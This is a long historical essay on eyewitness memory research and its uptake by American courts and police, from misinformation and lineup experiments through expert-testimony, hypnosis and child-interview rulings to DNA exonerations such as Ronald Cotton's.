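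Loftus and her co-authors also argued that some memories are blends. In an earlier experiment by Loftus, people saw a green car, read that it was blue, and then picked the colour they remembered from a wheel of thirty strips. Some of them picked a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that these people remembered both colours and chose a compromise. Loftus and her co-authors found this hard to believe because people were so sure of the blends, but they admitted that no test could rule out an intact memory that people couldn't retrieve. Later experimenters timed the answers on the modified test and found that misled people were as accurate as the others but slower, so the false detail interfered in some way even when it didn't change their choice.

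The most recent test supports a position between the two sides. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated the road-sign experiment online, using a crash made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. They found the effect, and it was smaller but still present when participants had four answer options and points to bet. Some misled people are therefore reporting the answer they think is expected, but others seem to have lost the memory or the ability to retrieve it.

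Many studies have shown that false details change people's reports. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants and puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, although it varies widely between studies. The two theories differ about whether the police can undo this effect. The same analysis found that warning people after they had received misinformation reduced its effect, which is easier to explain if some of them could still reach the original memory. Warnings are therefore worth giving, but interviewers still need to keep false details out of the interview.

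### Research on things the police control

Loftus's work first reached the courts through defence lawyers. She described it in *Psychology Today* in 1974 alongside a real criminal case, and lawyers who read the article began asking her and other psychologists to testify. Testifying exposed the psychologists to Wigmore's old objection about using averages to judge a particular witness.

Wells's 1978 article offered a way round the problem. He argued that research on system variables would generally be more useful to criminal justice than research on estimator variables, because it could prevent errors. (The wording of an interview question is a system variable too, so Loftus's results were as relevant to police training as to trials.)

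System variables are also easier to verify. The police know how many suspects were in a lineup and usually keep a picture of it, so an expert can check how fair it was. Information about the lighting or the length of the crime often comes only from the witness, whose memory is in dispute.

Experiments on system variables also don't have to match real conditions as closely. A psychologist would need participants who behave like real witnesses in almost every respect to estimate how often real witnesses are wrong, but not to find out which of two instructions works better. Students may make twice as many mistakes as robbery victims, or half as many, and still show which instruction the police should read out, as long as the same instruction works better for both groups. That condition was checked for one of the best-known findings.

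### Telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent

Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors* describes how Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested lineup instructions by staging a crime during a lecture. A man they had hired walked in, argued heatedly with the instructor and vandalised some equipment. Over the next three evenings, 100 of the students viewed live lineups, some with the vandal and some without him. Half heard instructions that implied they should choose someone, while the others were told they could choose nobody.

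Malpass and Devine published the results in 1981. When the vandal was absent from the lineup, 78% of the students who heard the biased instructions picked an innocent man, compared with 33% of those who heard the neutral ones. The neutral instructions didn't reduce correct identifications when he was present. Each of the four conditions had only about 25 students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 78% and 33% is too large to attribute to chance.

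The students knew by then that the crime was an experiment. Malpass and Devine (1980) had themselves written that this matters because people in such studies know that neither they nor the "offender" will suffer any consequences. A student who hears that she should choose someone may oblige the researcher, whereas as a real witness she would worry about sending an innocent man to prison. But a real witness might also feel more pressure to choose, because she wants the offender caught.

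In *Eyewitness Testimony*, Kohnken and Maass (1988) tested whether biased lineup instructions increase false identifications. They staged a theft in front of 76 students and later showed them a lineup without the thief. Half of the students learned before the lineup that the theft was staged, and the other half still believed it was real. The biased instructions increased false identifications only among those who knew it was staged. This result should worry anyone who wants to base a rule on student experiments, because the effect disappeared when people thought their choice mattered.

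I don't think it defeats the case for the neutral instruction, though. One experiment with about nineteen people in each condition can easily miss a real effect, and other attempts to make staged crimes seem real have given inconclusive results. The instruction is also true, costs nothing, and takes a few seconds to read out. The police need much less evidence to adopt it than to adopt a procedure that might let guilty people go.

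### Relative judgment and the sequential lineup

A third of Malpass and Devine's students picked an innocent man even when given a neutral instruction. In 1984 Wells attributed such errors to what he called relative judgment, the tendency of witnesses to choose whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. This works when the culprit is in the lineup, but it can lead witnesses to pick an innocent person when he is absent, because someone will still be the closest match.

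A later experiment by Wells and his colleagues shows the pattern best. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* describes how they staged a crime 200 times, for one witness at a time, and told every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup. The lineup included the culprit for 100 witnesses, and the researchers removed him without replacing him for the other 100.

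| Witness's choice | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The culprit | 54% | not possible |
| The most popular filler | 13% | 38% |
| One of the other four fillers | 12% | 30% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

If the 54% who picked the culprit had all recognised him and would have accepted no one else, removing him should have raised the rejections from 21% to about 75%. They rose only to 32%. Most of the witnesses who would have picked the culprit evidently chose someone else, and the largest share chose the same man. If that man had been the police's suspect, 38 of 100 witnesses would have wrongly identified him, despite having received a proper instruction.

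The experiment doesn't prove that witnesses compare the faces with one another. A witness might instead compare each face with her memory, consider any that look similar enough, and pick the most similar of those. If her standard is low, she will pick the next most similar face when the culprit is absent. Stopping witnesses from comparing faces helps only if comparison is the cause. The 38% figure also depends on how closely that filler resembled that culprit, so it can't serve as an estimate for real lineups.

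Police accepted a witness's pick from a single lineup that showed all the faces at once. Wells first suggested that they check the witness by starting with a blank lineup, in which everyone is a filler, without saying so. He found that people who chose somebody from the blank lineup were less credible when they saw the real one. The method screens out witnesses who will choose anyone, but it requires an extra lineup and misleads the witness about the first.

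In 1985 Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells tried to keep witnesses from comparing the faces in a lineup with one another. They staged a theft for students and showed some of them six photographs together and others one at a time. People in the sequential group decided on each face before they saw the next and couldn't go back. They didn't know how many photographs there would be, so they couldn't tell which one was the last. When the thief's photograph was absent, false identifications fell from 43% with the simultaneous lineup to 17% with the sequential one. When it was present, correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

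Lindsay and Wells concluded from this that the sequential lineup protects innocent people with almost no loss of correct identifications, and for years many psychologists recommended it to the police on that basis. But a drop that isn't significant in a small sample may still be real, and eight more missed culprits in every hundred such lineups would matter to a police chief. Correct and mistaken identifications also both fell, as one would expect if showing faces one at a time mainly made people more reluctant to choose anyone, without making them better at telling guilty from innocent. Later evidence has gone against a general sequential advantage. Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous* summarises a 2015 trial with actual witnesses, in which the sequential procedure only slightly reduced picks of people known to be innocent.

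### The officer who knows the suspect

Researchers had less direct evidence about who should run the lineup. By the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal had shown that experimenters who expected a certain result tended to get it from their participants. A detective who shows a witness six photographs and knows which one is the suspect is in much the same position. The remedy was to have the lineup run by someone who didn't know which person was the suspect. It came from experimental practice, such as double-blind drug trials, in which neither the patient nor the doctor knows who has the real drug.

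Psychologists recommended double-blind administration largely by analogy, before they had tested it much on lineups. One of the first direct tests, by Phillips and colleagues, did not appear until 1999, and its results were mixed. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect produced more false identifications than those who didn't, but only when they showed the faces one at a time with an observer in the room. This is a reason for caution when combining reforms, because in a sequential lineup the officer always knows which face the witness is looking at, so a small reaction is easier to connect with the suspect than when six faces are on the table.

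The experiment can't show how strongly a detective would influence a witness, because the students who ran its lineups had only just learned which photograph was the suspect and had no stake in the answer. A detective may have worked on the case for months and believe that the man is dangerous, so the effect may well be larger. Still, double-blind administration is easier to defend than the sequential lineup. Someone who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't steer a witness toward him, and it is hard to think of a reason why a witness with a good memory would need a hint.

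### What a confirming comment does

An officer's reaction can do harm even after the witness has chosen. To measure this, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman in a 1998 study and asked them to find him in a set of photographs that didn't include him. All 352 witnesses they studied picked someone, so all were wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person, and said nothing to the rest about their choice.

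The comment came too late to affect how well people saw the gunman or whom they chose. Yet those who heard the confirming version reported greater certainty at the time, a better view of the gunman, a clearer memory of him and a faster identification. Certainty and opportunity to view are both factors in the Manson test, so this was experimental evidence that the test is circular.

Because every witness in the experiment made a mistaken identification, it couldn't show whether the comment also raises the confidence of witnesses who are right. If it raised everyone's confidence equally, confident witnesses would still be more accurate than hesitant ones. A follow-up in 2002 included the culprit in some lineups and found that the comment raised confidence mainly among mistaken witnesses, which made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

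Watching a video and hearing one remark from a stranger only weakly resembles a victim's experience of dealing with the same detective for months. But this finding has some support outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom, who answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler.

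In a second experiment, Wells and Bradfield tested a remedy by asking some people how certain they were before giving them any feedback. The feedback then had less effect, though it still changed some of their other answers. This is the experimental basis for taking a confidence statement immediately after the choice. A judge can't get the same information later by asking the witness whether the officer's comment made any difference, because people who denied being influenced showed as large an effect as people who admitted it.

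## Experts, hypnosis and child witnesses change admissibility, 1973–1994

American courts began to act on research about suggestion before most police departments did. Between 1973 and 1994, some courts let psychologists explain this research to juries, restricted testimony from witnesses who had been hypnotized, and started to examine how investigators had questioned children.

### Amaral and the refusal to hear experts

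In April 1973 a federal jury convicted Manuel Amaral of robbing a bank. His lawyer had wanted Bertram Raven, a psychologist, to tell the jury how stress affects perception and why eyewitnesses in general are unreliable. Neither side could find a court ruling on such testimony. The trial judge refused to allow it because he thought jurors should decide how much weight to give a witness, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision.

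The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Amaral* (1973) set four requirements for expert testimony. The expert must be qualified, the subject must be a proper one for an expert, the testimony must fit a generally accepted theory, and its value must outweigh the risk of prejudice. A proper subject is one the average person doesn't fully understand. Most courts that followed *Amaral* decided that eyewitness error failed this requirement, reasoning that everyone knows people make mistakes.

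The Ninth Circuit relied more on cross-examination, in which a defence lawyer can ask a witness about her view of the robber, her attention and anything that distracted her. The judges also noted that the witnesses had not all been under the same stress, because one had watched the robber from the safety of her house.

Stress research would indeed have added little about that witness. But cross-examination works best on witnesses who are lying or unsure, and some participants in the experiments on suggestion had been sincere and certain but wrong. A lawyer can't get a witness to admit that a detail came from a detective's question if she believes she saw it. Appeals courts still upheld every exclusion of such an expert for the next ten years.

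### Three courts change their minds

The first reversal came in 1983, in the Arizona Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Chapple*. A jury had convicted Dolan Chapple of three murders committed during a drug deal. The only evidence that he was the killer known as "Dee" came from Malcolm Scott and his sister, Pamela Buck, neither of whom had seen Dee before the events surrounding the murders. Within days of the crime, Scott told detectives that a photograph of another man, James Logan, resembled Dee. Three months later he saw a photograph of Chapple and didn't pick it. In January 1979, thirteen months after the murders, he picked Chapple from an array that didn't include Logan, and he didn't remember seeing Chapple's picture before. Buck then picked Chapple from the same array.

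Elizabeth Loftus was ready to testify for the defence that people forget fastest at first, so Scott's early remark about Logan may have been more reliable than his later choice. She would also have told the jury that he might have recognised Chapple from the earlier photograph rather than from the crime, and that a brother and sister who talk over a description can make each other more certain. The trial judge thought all of this was within jurors' common experience and that the defence could bring it out in cross-examination.

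The Arizona court disagreed. It reasoned that jurors know memories fade but probably don't know how quickly, and that a lawyer who argues the point without evidence may seem to be contradicting common sense. Prosecutors had complained that Loftus would speak only in general terms and wouldn't say whether Scott and Buck were mistaken, but the court counted this in her favour. Its approach also met Wigmore's old objection about averages, because the expert would explain the research and leave the jurors to apply it. The court said it did not want experts to estimate how likely a witness was to be right.

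Justice Hays dissented. He was reluctant "to permit academia to take over the fact-finding function of the jury", and asked what would stop experts from attacking every other mental faculty. The majority replied that the facts of the case were unusual and that it would normally uphold a judge's decision to exclude such an expert.

The Supreme Court of California followed in *People v. McDonald* (1984). Eddie McDonald had been sentenced to death for a street killing in Long Beach. Seven witnesses had identified him, several hesitantly. An eighth, called by the prosecution, said he was not the man, and six defence witnesses testified that he was in Alabama at the time. The trial judge had refused to let a psychologist, Robert Shomer, testify.

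The California court answered the objections to such experts. It said an expert can't usurp the jury's role, because jurors remain free to reject what he says, and it quoted Wigmore's treatise, which dismissed the phrase as "empty rhetoric". It also held that an expert can help jurors even on a subject they already know something about. Most people know that distance and bad light cause mistakes, but fewer know that white witnesses who have had a lot of contact with Black people may be no better at recognising Black strangers than those who haven't. Finally, the court thought it would be ironic to exclude the psychologist for fear that he would impress jurors too much, when the eyewitnesses were far more likely to do so.

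Under the resulting narrow rule, a court ordinarily errs if it excludes a qualified expert when the identification is a key part of the case, little else supports it, and the expert will discuss specific factors that appear in the evidence and that jurors may not understand.

The third decision, *United States v. Downing* (1985), came from the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Twelve business people had identified John Downing as "Reverend Claymore", who had cheated them out of goods on credit. The court held that federal judges can't ban this kind of expert altogether. They must hold a hearing on whether the science is reliable and whether it might mislead the jury, and the defence must show a "fit" between the research and the identifications in the case. The US Supreme Court borrowed the fit requirement in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which set the test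 that federal judges now apply to all scientific experts.

### What happened when a judge examined the science

Downing's hearing in March 1985 went badly for him. His expert was Robert Buckhout of Brooklyn College. The government called Michael McCloskey, whose experiments with Maria Zaragoza had challenged Loftus's account of the misinformation effect.

Buckhout's main evidence on forgetting was a study in which people saw a face for a minute or less, and correct identifications fell from 60% after a week to 20% after eleven months. Downing's accusers had each spent five to forty-five minutes with Claymore, and about three years had passed before the trial. Buckhout was willing to extrapolate from this study to the case, although he conceded that such a meeting provides "all the ingredients of a good memory of a person's face". McCloskey said that nobody could properly do so. Memory in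 the study also declined in a straight line, whereas Loftus had been ready to tell the Arizona jury that forgetting is fast at first and then levels off.

Buckhout also testified that witnesses absorb information they learn after an event. He gave the example of a witness who first mentioned a beard at the trial, after seeing photographs of bearded men. McCloskey replied that his own research suggested this did not happen. In *United States v. Downing* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania treated these disagreements as a sign that the research was inconsistent. The judge refused to admit Buckhout's testimony and reinstated the conviction.

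McCloskey had good reason to doubt the forgetting evidence, but he was too quick to treat the effect of later information as unproven. His own experiments had reproduced the effect, and he disputed only whether later information harmed the original memory. A jury needs to know whether a witness's report can change, and on that question his results agreed with Loftus's.

### Was the science ready?

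Two years earlier, McCloskey and Egeth (1983) had argued more broadly, in *Eyewitness Identification*, that there was no good evidence that experts would routinely help jurors to judge witnesses, and that experts might do harm, for instance by making jurors distrust good witnesses along with bad ones. Psychologists who favoured testifying replied that innocent people were already going to prison on mistaken identifications, and that imperfect knowledge could still correct jurors' misconceptions. The two sides disagreed partly about who should have to prove their case. Studies of whether experts help jurors have since produced mixed results, as Rakoff and Loftus (2018) acknowledge in *The Intractability of Inaccurate Eyewitness Identification*.

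Other critics objected that almost all of the research consisted of simulations. Penrod and Cutler (1989) answered them in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* with a combined analysis of 128 studies and 16,950 participants. Whether a study took place in a laboratory or in the field seemed at first to explain 35% of the variation in performance, but the figure fell to 3% once the researchers allowed for differences in factors such as viewing time and attention. The laboratory setting itself therefore apparently made little difference to how well people remembered faces. However, the field studies were also experiments, and their participants had not been threatened with a gun.

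Later surveys provide better evidence against the claim that jurors already know what the expert would tell them. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reported a telephone survey of the US public, weighted to match the population, in which 63% thought memory works like a video camera and 37% would convict on the word of one confident eyewitness. All sixteen professors they asked, each with more than ten years of experience in memory research, disagreed with both statements. Simons and Chabris chose statements they expected people to get wrong, so the survey can't show how much the public knows about memory in general. Judges aren't well placed to decide what is common knowledge. Wise and colleagues describe a survey in which 160 US judges averaged 55% on fourteen questions about eyewitnesses and rated jurors' knowledge more highly than the experts did.

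*On the "General Acceptance" of Eyewitness Testimony Research* (Kassin, Tubb and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 64 psychologists to measure how much they agreed about thirty findings. The findings that at least 80% considered reliable enough for court included the effects of question wording, lineup instructions and information learned after the event, and the suggestibility of children and of people under hypnosis.

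The claim that high stress makes witnesses less accurate didn't pass, with only 60% of experts endorsing it, down from 71% in an earlier survey. Yet the appeals court in *Downing* had used stress as its main example of something an expert could teach a jury. Kassin, Tubb and colleagues (2002) defended the drop, which was not statistically significant, as proper caution about a question that nobody had studied further. Experts in a more recent survey largely agreed that very high stress impairs testimony.

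Expert agreement also doesn't guarantee that a finding will last. Researchers have since qualified two of the findings that experts endorsed in 2001, the sequential lineup's effect on errors and the weak link between confidence and accuracy. Loftus had been ready to tell the Arizona jury that confidence and accuracy were unrelated, and the California court repeated the claim at length. Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, in *Eyewitness suspect identification*, agree that the current evidence calls for a more nuanced view. Courts had no updated survey for more than twenty years, until Garrett, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues (2025) surveyed 76 scientists in *New Insights on Expert Opinion About Eyewitness Memory Research*.

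McCloskey's co-author, Egeth, accepted in 1993 that the research was getting better, but still saw little reason to think that psychologists could help juries with matters such as stress, weapons or race. His paper, *What Do We Not Know About Eyewitness Identification* (Egeth, 1993), responded to an article in which Wells argued that the research could improve police lineups. Wells was writing about system variables, whereas stress, weapons and race are all estimator variables.

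### Experts after Downing

Some federal courts followed *Downing* quickly. In *United States v. Sebetich* (1985), the Third Circuit vacated a robbery conviction so that the trial judge could hold the required hearing. Other courts changed less. In *United States v. Moore* (1986), the Fifth Circuit noted that judges were showing a "new willingness" to consider these experts, but that same year, in *United States v. Langford*, the Ninth Circuit still relied on *Amaral* to uphold the exclusion of expert testimony.

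Most American courts eventually let the trial judge decide whether to admit expert testimony on eyewitness memory, subject to review on appeal. The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia refused to review decisions to exclude it. When the court declined to reconsider this position in 2012, Judge Rosemary Barkett wrote in dissent that it conflicted with every other federal circuit and with all but five of the states that had considered the question.

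Pennsylvania's state courts banned such experts outright until 2014, when *Commonwealth v. Walker* let trial judges decide whether to admit them in cases where the prosecution relies wholly or mainly on eyewitnesses. Before that ruling, a defendant in Philadelphia could ask for an expert only if he faced a federal charge. Federal judges there had been holding *Downing* hearings for almost thirty years.

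### Hypnosis: from safeguards to bans

The California court in *McDonald* distinguished psychologists' testimony from evidence produced by new techniques, such as lie detectors and hypnosis. It reasoned that jurors can treat an expert's opinion with normal scepticism but may think a technique is more certain than it is. Courts therefore required proof that scientists generally accept a technique before admitting its results.

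American police began to hypnotise witnesses in large numbers in the 1970s, hoping to recover details that the witnesses couldn't otherwise recall. Simons and Chabris later found that 55% of the people they surveyed thought hypnosis was useful in helping witnesses recall crimes accurately, but none of their sixteen experts agreed.

Two experiments published in *Science* in 1983 show the problem. Jane Dywan and Kenneth Bowers had people spend a week trying to recall sixty pictures, then hypnotised some of them. Those most responsive to hypnosis recalled about twice as many additional pictures as the comparison group, but made about three times as many errors. Jean-Roch Laurence and Campbell Perry hypnotised 27 highly responsive people and suggested to them that loud noises had woken them one night in the previous week. Afterwards, 13 said with conviction that this had really happened. Few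 witnesses are as responsive as these volunteers, but police have no easy way to tell which ones are.

New Jersey first tried to make hypnosis safe. In *State v. Hurd* (1981), a woman whom somebody had stabbed in her bed couldn't or wouldn't name her attacker. Under hypnosis, with police officers in the room, she answered yes when an officer asked whether it was her former husband, Paul Hurd. She later doubted this, and the hypnotist and a detective encouraged her to accept it. The state's Supreme Court kept her identification out, but ruled that other witnesses could testify after hypnosis if the prosecution showed by clear and convincing evidence that the session had met six conditions:

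- A psychiatrist or psychologist with experience of hypnosis conducts it.
- That person is independent of the police, the prosecution and the defence.
- There is a record of everything the police told the hypnotist beforehand.
- The witness first gives a detailed account of what she remembers without hypnosis.
- There is a recording of all contact between the hypnotist and the witness.
- Nobody else is present.

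These rules would have stopped the officer's question about Hurd. Like later advice on lineups, they call for an independent administrator, an early statement and a recording. But they protect a witness only from other people's suggestions. A hypnotised witness may also fill gaps in her memory with imagined details and then become sure of them, and an independent hypnotist can't prevent or detect that.

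California's Supreme Court rejected safeguards for this reason in *People v. Shirley* (1982), two years after Minnesota became the first state to exclude testimony that followed hypnosis. Many states adopted bans, but they usually let witnesses repeat what they had said before the session if there was a written record of it. New Jersey dropped its six conditions and adopted a ban in 2006.

The US Supreme Court limited these bans in *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987). Vickie Rock had shot her husband during a quarrel. After two sessions of hypnosis she remembered that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when he grabbed her arm. An expert found that the gun was defective and could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Arkansas courts didn't let her tell the jury what she had remembered since the hypnosis. By five votes to four, the Court held that a state may not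 automatically exclude all such testimony from a defendant, because defendants have a constitutional right to testify in their own defence. States could still exclude such testimony from other witnesses. The case also shows that a flat ban can keep out testimony that physical evidence supports.

Texas courts took longer to abandon the practice. From 1988 they admitted testimony given after hypnosis if the judge found it trustworthy, and the state police ran a hypnosis programme until 2021. A 2023 statute ended the use of such testimony in criminal trials, too late for people already convicted. According to Law360's *Justices Decline Review In Texas Hypnosis Death Row Case*, one death row prisoner argued that his conviction rested on eyewitness testimony influenced by hypnosis. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2026, which left his conviction in place without deciding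 whether hypnosis is reliable.

### The Wee Care interviews

Child witnesses posed a different problem because courts can do without hypnosis, but in many sexual abuse cases a child's account is almost the only evidence.

Kelly Michaels taught at the Wee Care nursery in Maplewood, New Jersey, for about seven months. In April 1985, soon after she left, a nurse took a four-year-old pupil's temperature rectally, and he said that his teacher did the same thing to him. Investigators then interviewed the other children. In 1988 a jury convicted Michaels of 115 offences against twenty of them, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison.

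Nobody recorded the earliest interviews. In the interviews that survive, investigators asked leading questions, often many times, and told children what their classmates had supposedly said. They praised children who accused Michaels and showed disappointment with those who didn't. They described her as a bad person and invited children to help keep her in jail. Some children resisted for a long time before they agreed. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1993, and the prosecution took the case to the state Supreme Court. Maggie Bruck and Stephen Ceci, psychologists who studied children's memory, wrote a brief on the research for that court, and more than forty other scientists signed it.

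### How far questioning can change a child's account

In the best-known experiment from this period, Michelle Leichtman and Ceci arranged for a man called Sam Stone to visit preschool classes. He stayed for about two minutes, said hello and left without touching anything. For several weeks beforehand, some of the children had heard stories about how clumsy he was. After the visit, these children had four interviews with suggestive questions that presupposed he had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked what had happened.

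| Three- and four-year-olds who had heard both the stories and the suggestions | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Said without prompting that Sam Stone had done at least one of these things | 46% |
| Said so when asked about the book or the bear | 72% |
| Said they had seen him do it | 44% |
| Still said so when the interviewer gently challenged them | 21% |

Children who had heard neither the stories nor the suggestions made no false accusations when they described the visit in their own words, but about 10% of the youngest made one when asked about the book or the bear. Five- and six-year-olds were less suggestible than the younger children, but still somewhat suggestible. Ceci also showed videos of some of the children to professionals who worked on children's testimony, who did poorly at telling the accurate accounts from the false ones.

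Other researchers argued that findings about a torn book didn't carry over to sexual abuse, because children would resist suggestions about their own bodies. Karen Saywitz, Gail Goodman and colleagues had tested this in 1991 with 72 girls aged five and seven who had had a medical check-up, which for half of them included a genital examination. Most of the girls who had been examined this way didn't mention it until an interviewer asked directly, and very few of the others wrongly said that it had happened. So a rule against all direct questions would leave some real abuse undiscovered.

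The two results are compatible. Saywitz and Goodman's interviewers put no pressure on the girls, whereas the Sam Stone children had repeatedly heard the same false story. Sena Garven and colleagues later separated the effects of pressure from those of leading questions, using interviewing techniques from the McMartin preschool case in California. A visitor read a story to children aged three to six. A week later, those who heard only suggestive questions agreed with 17% of false accusations against him. Other children were also told what their classmates had supposedly said, and received praise or disapproval for their answers. They agreed with 58%, in interviews that lasted about five minutes. The study appeared in 1998, too late to influence the ruling on Michaels, but it tested much the same techniques.

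### The taint hearing

In *State v. Michaels* (1994), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the reversal, ruling that the questioning had been improper. The court said that before any new trial, the defendant must first show the judge "some evidence" that an interview was suggestive or coercive, a threshold it reused for lineups in *Henderson* (2011). If she does, the prosecution must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the child's account is still reliable enough to hear. It could point, for example, to something the child said spontaneously before anyone questioned him. The prosecution dropped the charges against Michaels later in 1994.

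The court borrowed the language of the Manson test and called reliability the linchpin, but the two tests lead to different results when a judge is unsure. A federal judge who can't tell how far a showup has changed a witness's memory will usually admit the identification, whereas under *Michaels* a judge who can't tell whether questioning created the child's account must exclude it. Given how badly professionals did with the Sam Stone videos, judges will often be unable to tell, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the list of factors they consider.

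Few states have copied the ruling in full. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided in 2003 that a judge may consider taint when deciding whether a young child is competent to testify. Many other courts have left the matter to cross-examination and experts. They worry mainly that a separate hearing delays trials and may put children through more questioning. But a judge can often examine a recording without calling the child, and cross-examination is a poor remedy for a suggestion the child now believes.

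### Interviews with a script

In 1992, England became the first country to issue official guidance for police and social workers on video-recorded interviews with children. The interviewer was to build rapport, let the child talk freely, and only then ask questions, starting with open ones. Courts could play the recording as the child's main evidence, so judges and jurors could see how the account had emerged.

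The most thoroughly tested script comes from Michael Lamb and colleagues at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, who published it in 2000. The interviewer explains that the child may say "I don't know" and should correct any mistakes. The child then practises by describing a neutral event, such as a birthday. Next, the interviewer asks why the child has come, follows up with prompts such as "Tell me everything that happened", and saves yes-or-no questions for essential details still missing at the end.

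In studies of real investigations in several countries, interviewers who used the script asked at least three times as many open questions as before, and about half as many suggestive questions or questions that offered a choice of answers. Ordinary training had changed their questioning much less. Interviewers often finished a course able to explain why open questions are better, but kept asking the same kinds of questions as before. Even with the script, they needed regular feedback to maintain the improvement. In most of these cases nobody knew for certain what had happened to the child, so the studies are better evidence about interviewers' behaviour than about accuracy. But laboratory research gives good reason to expect that open questions produce more accurate answers. The script also can't undo the effect of what someone, such as a frightened parent, said to the child before the interview.

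### Why one remedy wouldn't suit all three

A ban is the easiest remedy for a judge to apply, because it requires evidence only that a method generally does more harm than good, and nobody has to work out which witnesses it misled. A ban was practical for hypnosis because police can investigate crimes without it. They can't do without eyewitnesses or children's accounts, so courts couldn't exclude all such testimony that suggestion might have influenced.

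Courts can let an expert testify without excluding any other evidence, which may be why most came to accept it. It is also the weakest protection, because the defence has to find and pay the expert, the judge has to allow the testimony, and the case has to reach a jury. Even then, the results of a suggestive photo array or interview stay in evidence, so the police have little reason to improve their methods.

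In a taint hearing, a judge examines how a particular witness was questioned and can exclude the resulting testimony. This requires a record of the interviews. Michaels's lawyers could show what the investigators had said because many interviews were taped, but there were no tapes of the earliest ones, which might have mattered most. Under New Jersey's rule, a prosecutor who has to prove that a child's account is reliable has good reason to want interviews recorded from the first one on, and to want interviewers to use a script that will hold up when the judge watches the recording.

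## DNA exonerations produce the first national police guide, 1989–2001

None of these rulings specified how police should run a lineup, and most departments kept their existing procedures. Gary Wells told the Association for Psychological Science that until the mid-1990s the legal system largely ignored the experiments, apart from occasional expert testimony in court. When researchers asked why, they were told that their participants were "not real eyewitnesses" and that a real witness would be too cautious to make such mistakes.

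Some evidence supported the objection. Kohnken and Maass had found that biased instructions misled only the students who knew the crime was staged. Even decades of police experience couldn't settle the matter, because a detective usually can't tell when a witness has picked an innocent suspect.

Some police had written advice. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) traces it to 1967, when the district attorney and public defender of Clark County, Nevada, sent local police a fifteen-item checklist. One item forbade officers to suggest that the suspect was in the lineup. Wells's 1988 handbook for police contained 131 recommendations. But the various guidelines contradicted one another, and many predated the best research. One Canadian guideline let police show a witness the suspect alone after she had failed to pick him from a lineup. Officers who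 ignored the advice usually risked only awkward questions in cross-examination.

In 1989, DNA tests on old evidence began to free American prisoners. For the first time, investigators could check the accounts of many real witnesses against evidence that didn't depend on memory.

### Ronald Cotton and Jennifer Thompson

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her. She tried to keep his appearance clear in her mind. The detective, Mike Gauldin, later told PBS that he had "great confidence" in her ability to identify him. She helped the police make a composite picture, and someone told them it resembled a local man, Ronald Cotton.

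A few days after the crime, Thompson looked at a photo array. She recalled in a Frontline interview, *Jennifer Thompson*, that this was very difficult and that she could rule out some of the men at once. According to the National Research Council, she narrowed the six photographs to two before choosing Cotton's. The police then held a live lineup, in which Cotton was the only man she had already seen in the photographs. She hesitated for several minutes between him and a volunteer.

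| Stage | What Thompson said | What detectives told her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo array | "I think this is the guy", then "Positive" when the detective said "You're sure" | "You did great" |
| Live lineup | Cotton "looks the most like him", then "Yes" when the detective asked if she was certain | He was the man she had picked from the photographs |
| Trial | She was "absolutely sure" | |

A man had raped a second woman in a similar break-in that month, and she picked somebody else from the lineup. *Convicted by Juries, Exonerated by Science* (Connors, Lundregan and colleagues, 1996) reports that the judge didn't let the jury hear this. The jury convicted Cotton in January 1985, but the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded this evidence. By then the second woman had also decided that Cotton was her attacker. In November 1987 another jury convicted him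 of both rapes, and he received a sentence of life plus 54 years.

Before the second trial, a prisoner named Bobby Poole told another inmate that he had committed the crimes. The judge kept this from the jury as well. Thompson saw Poole in court and said, "I have never seen him in my life."

In 1994 two new lawyers took over Cotton's case and obtained permission for DNA tests. The samples from one woman had deteriorated too far, but those from the other excluded Cotton and matched Poole, whose DNA was in the state's database of violent offenders. Cotton left prison on 30 June 1995, after ten and a half years. Gauldin later became a police chief and was the first in North Carolina to introduce new practices that included double-blind lineups. The state eventually adopted such practices for all its police.

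The way Thompson chose may partly explain why she first picked Cotton. In one experiment that Wells and colleagues review, witnesses who worked by elimination made more false identifications than those who said the face "just popped out". The detectives' praise can't explain her first choice, because it came afterwards. The praise and the repeated showing of Cotton are more likely to explain how "I think" became "absolutely sure". Thompson has said that the remarks made her more confident, but she said so years later, and people are poor judges of how much such comments affect them. The Manson test offered Cotton little protection, since Thompson had paid close attention, had seen his photograph within days of the crime, and was certain by the trial.

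### What the exonerations can and can't show

The US Justice Department commissioned the study by Connors and colleagues, which collected 28 cases in which DNA had cleared someone after conviction. All 28 involved sexual assault, and the prisoners, all men, had served almost seven years on average. In each of the 22 cases without a murder, the victim had identified the wrong man both before and during the trial. Witnesses had also identified the defendant in two of the six murder cases, bringing the total with a mistaken identification to 24 of 28, or 86%.

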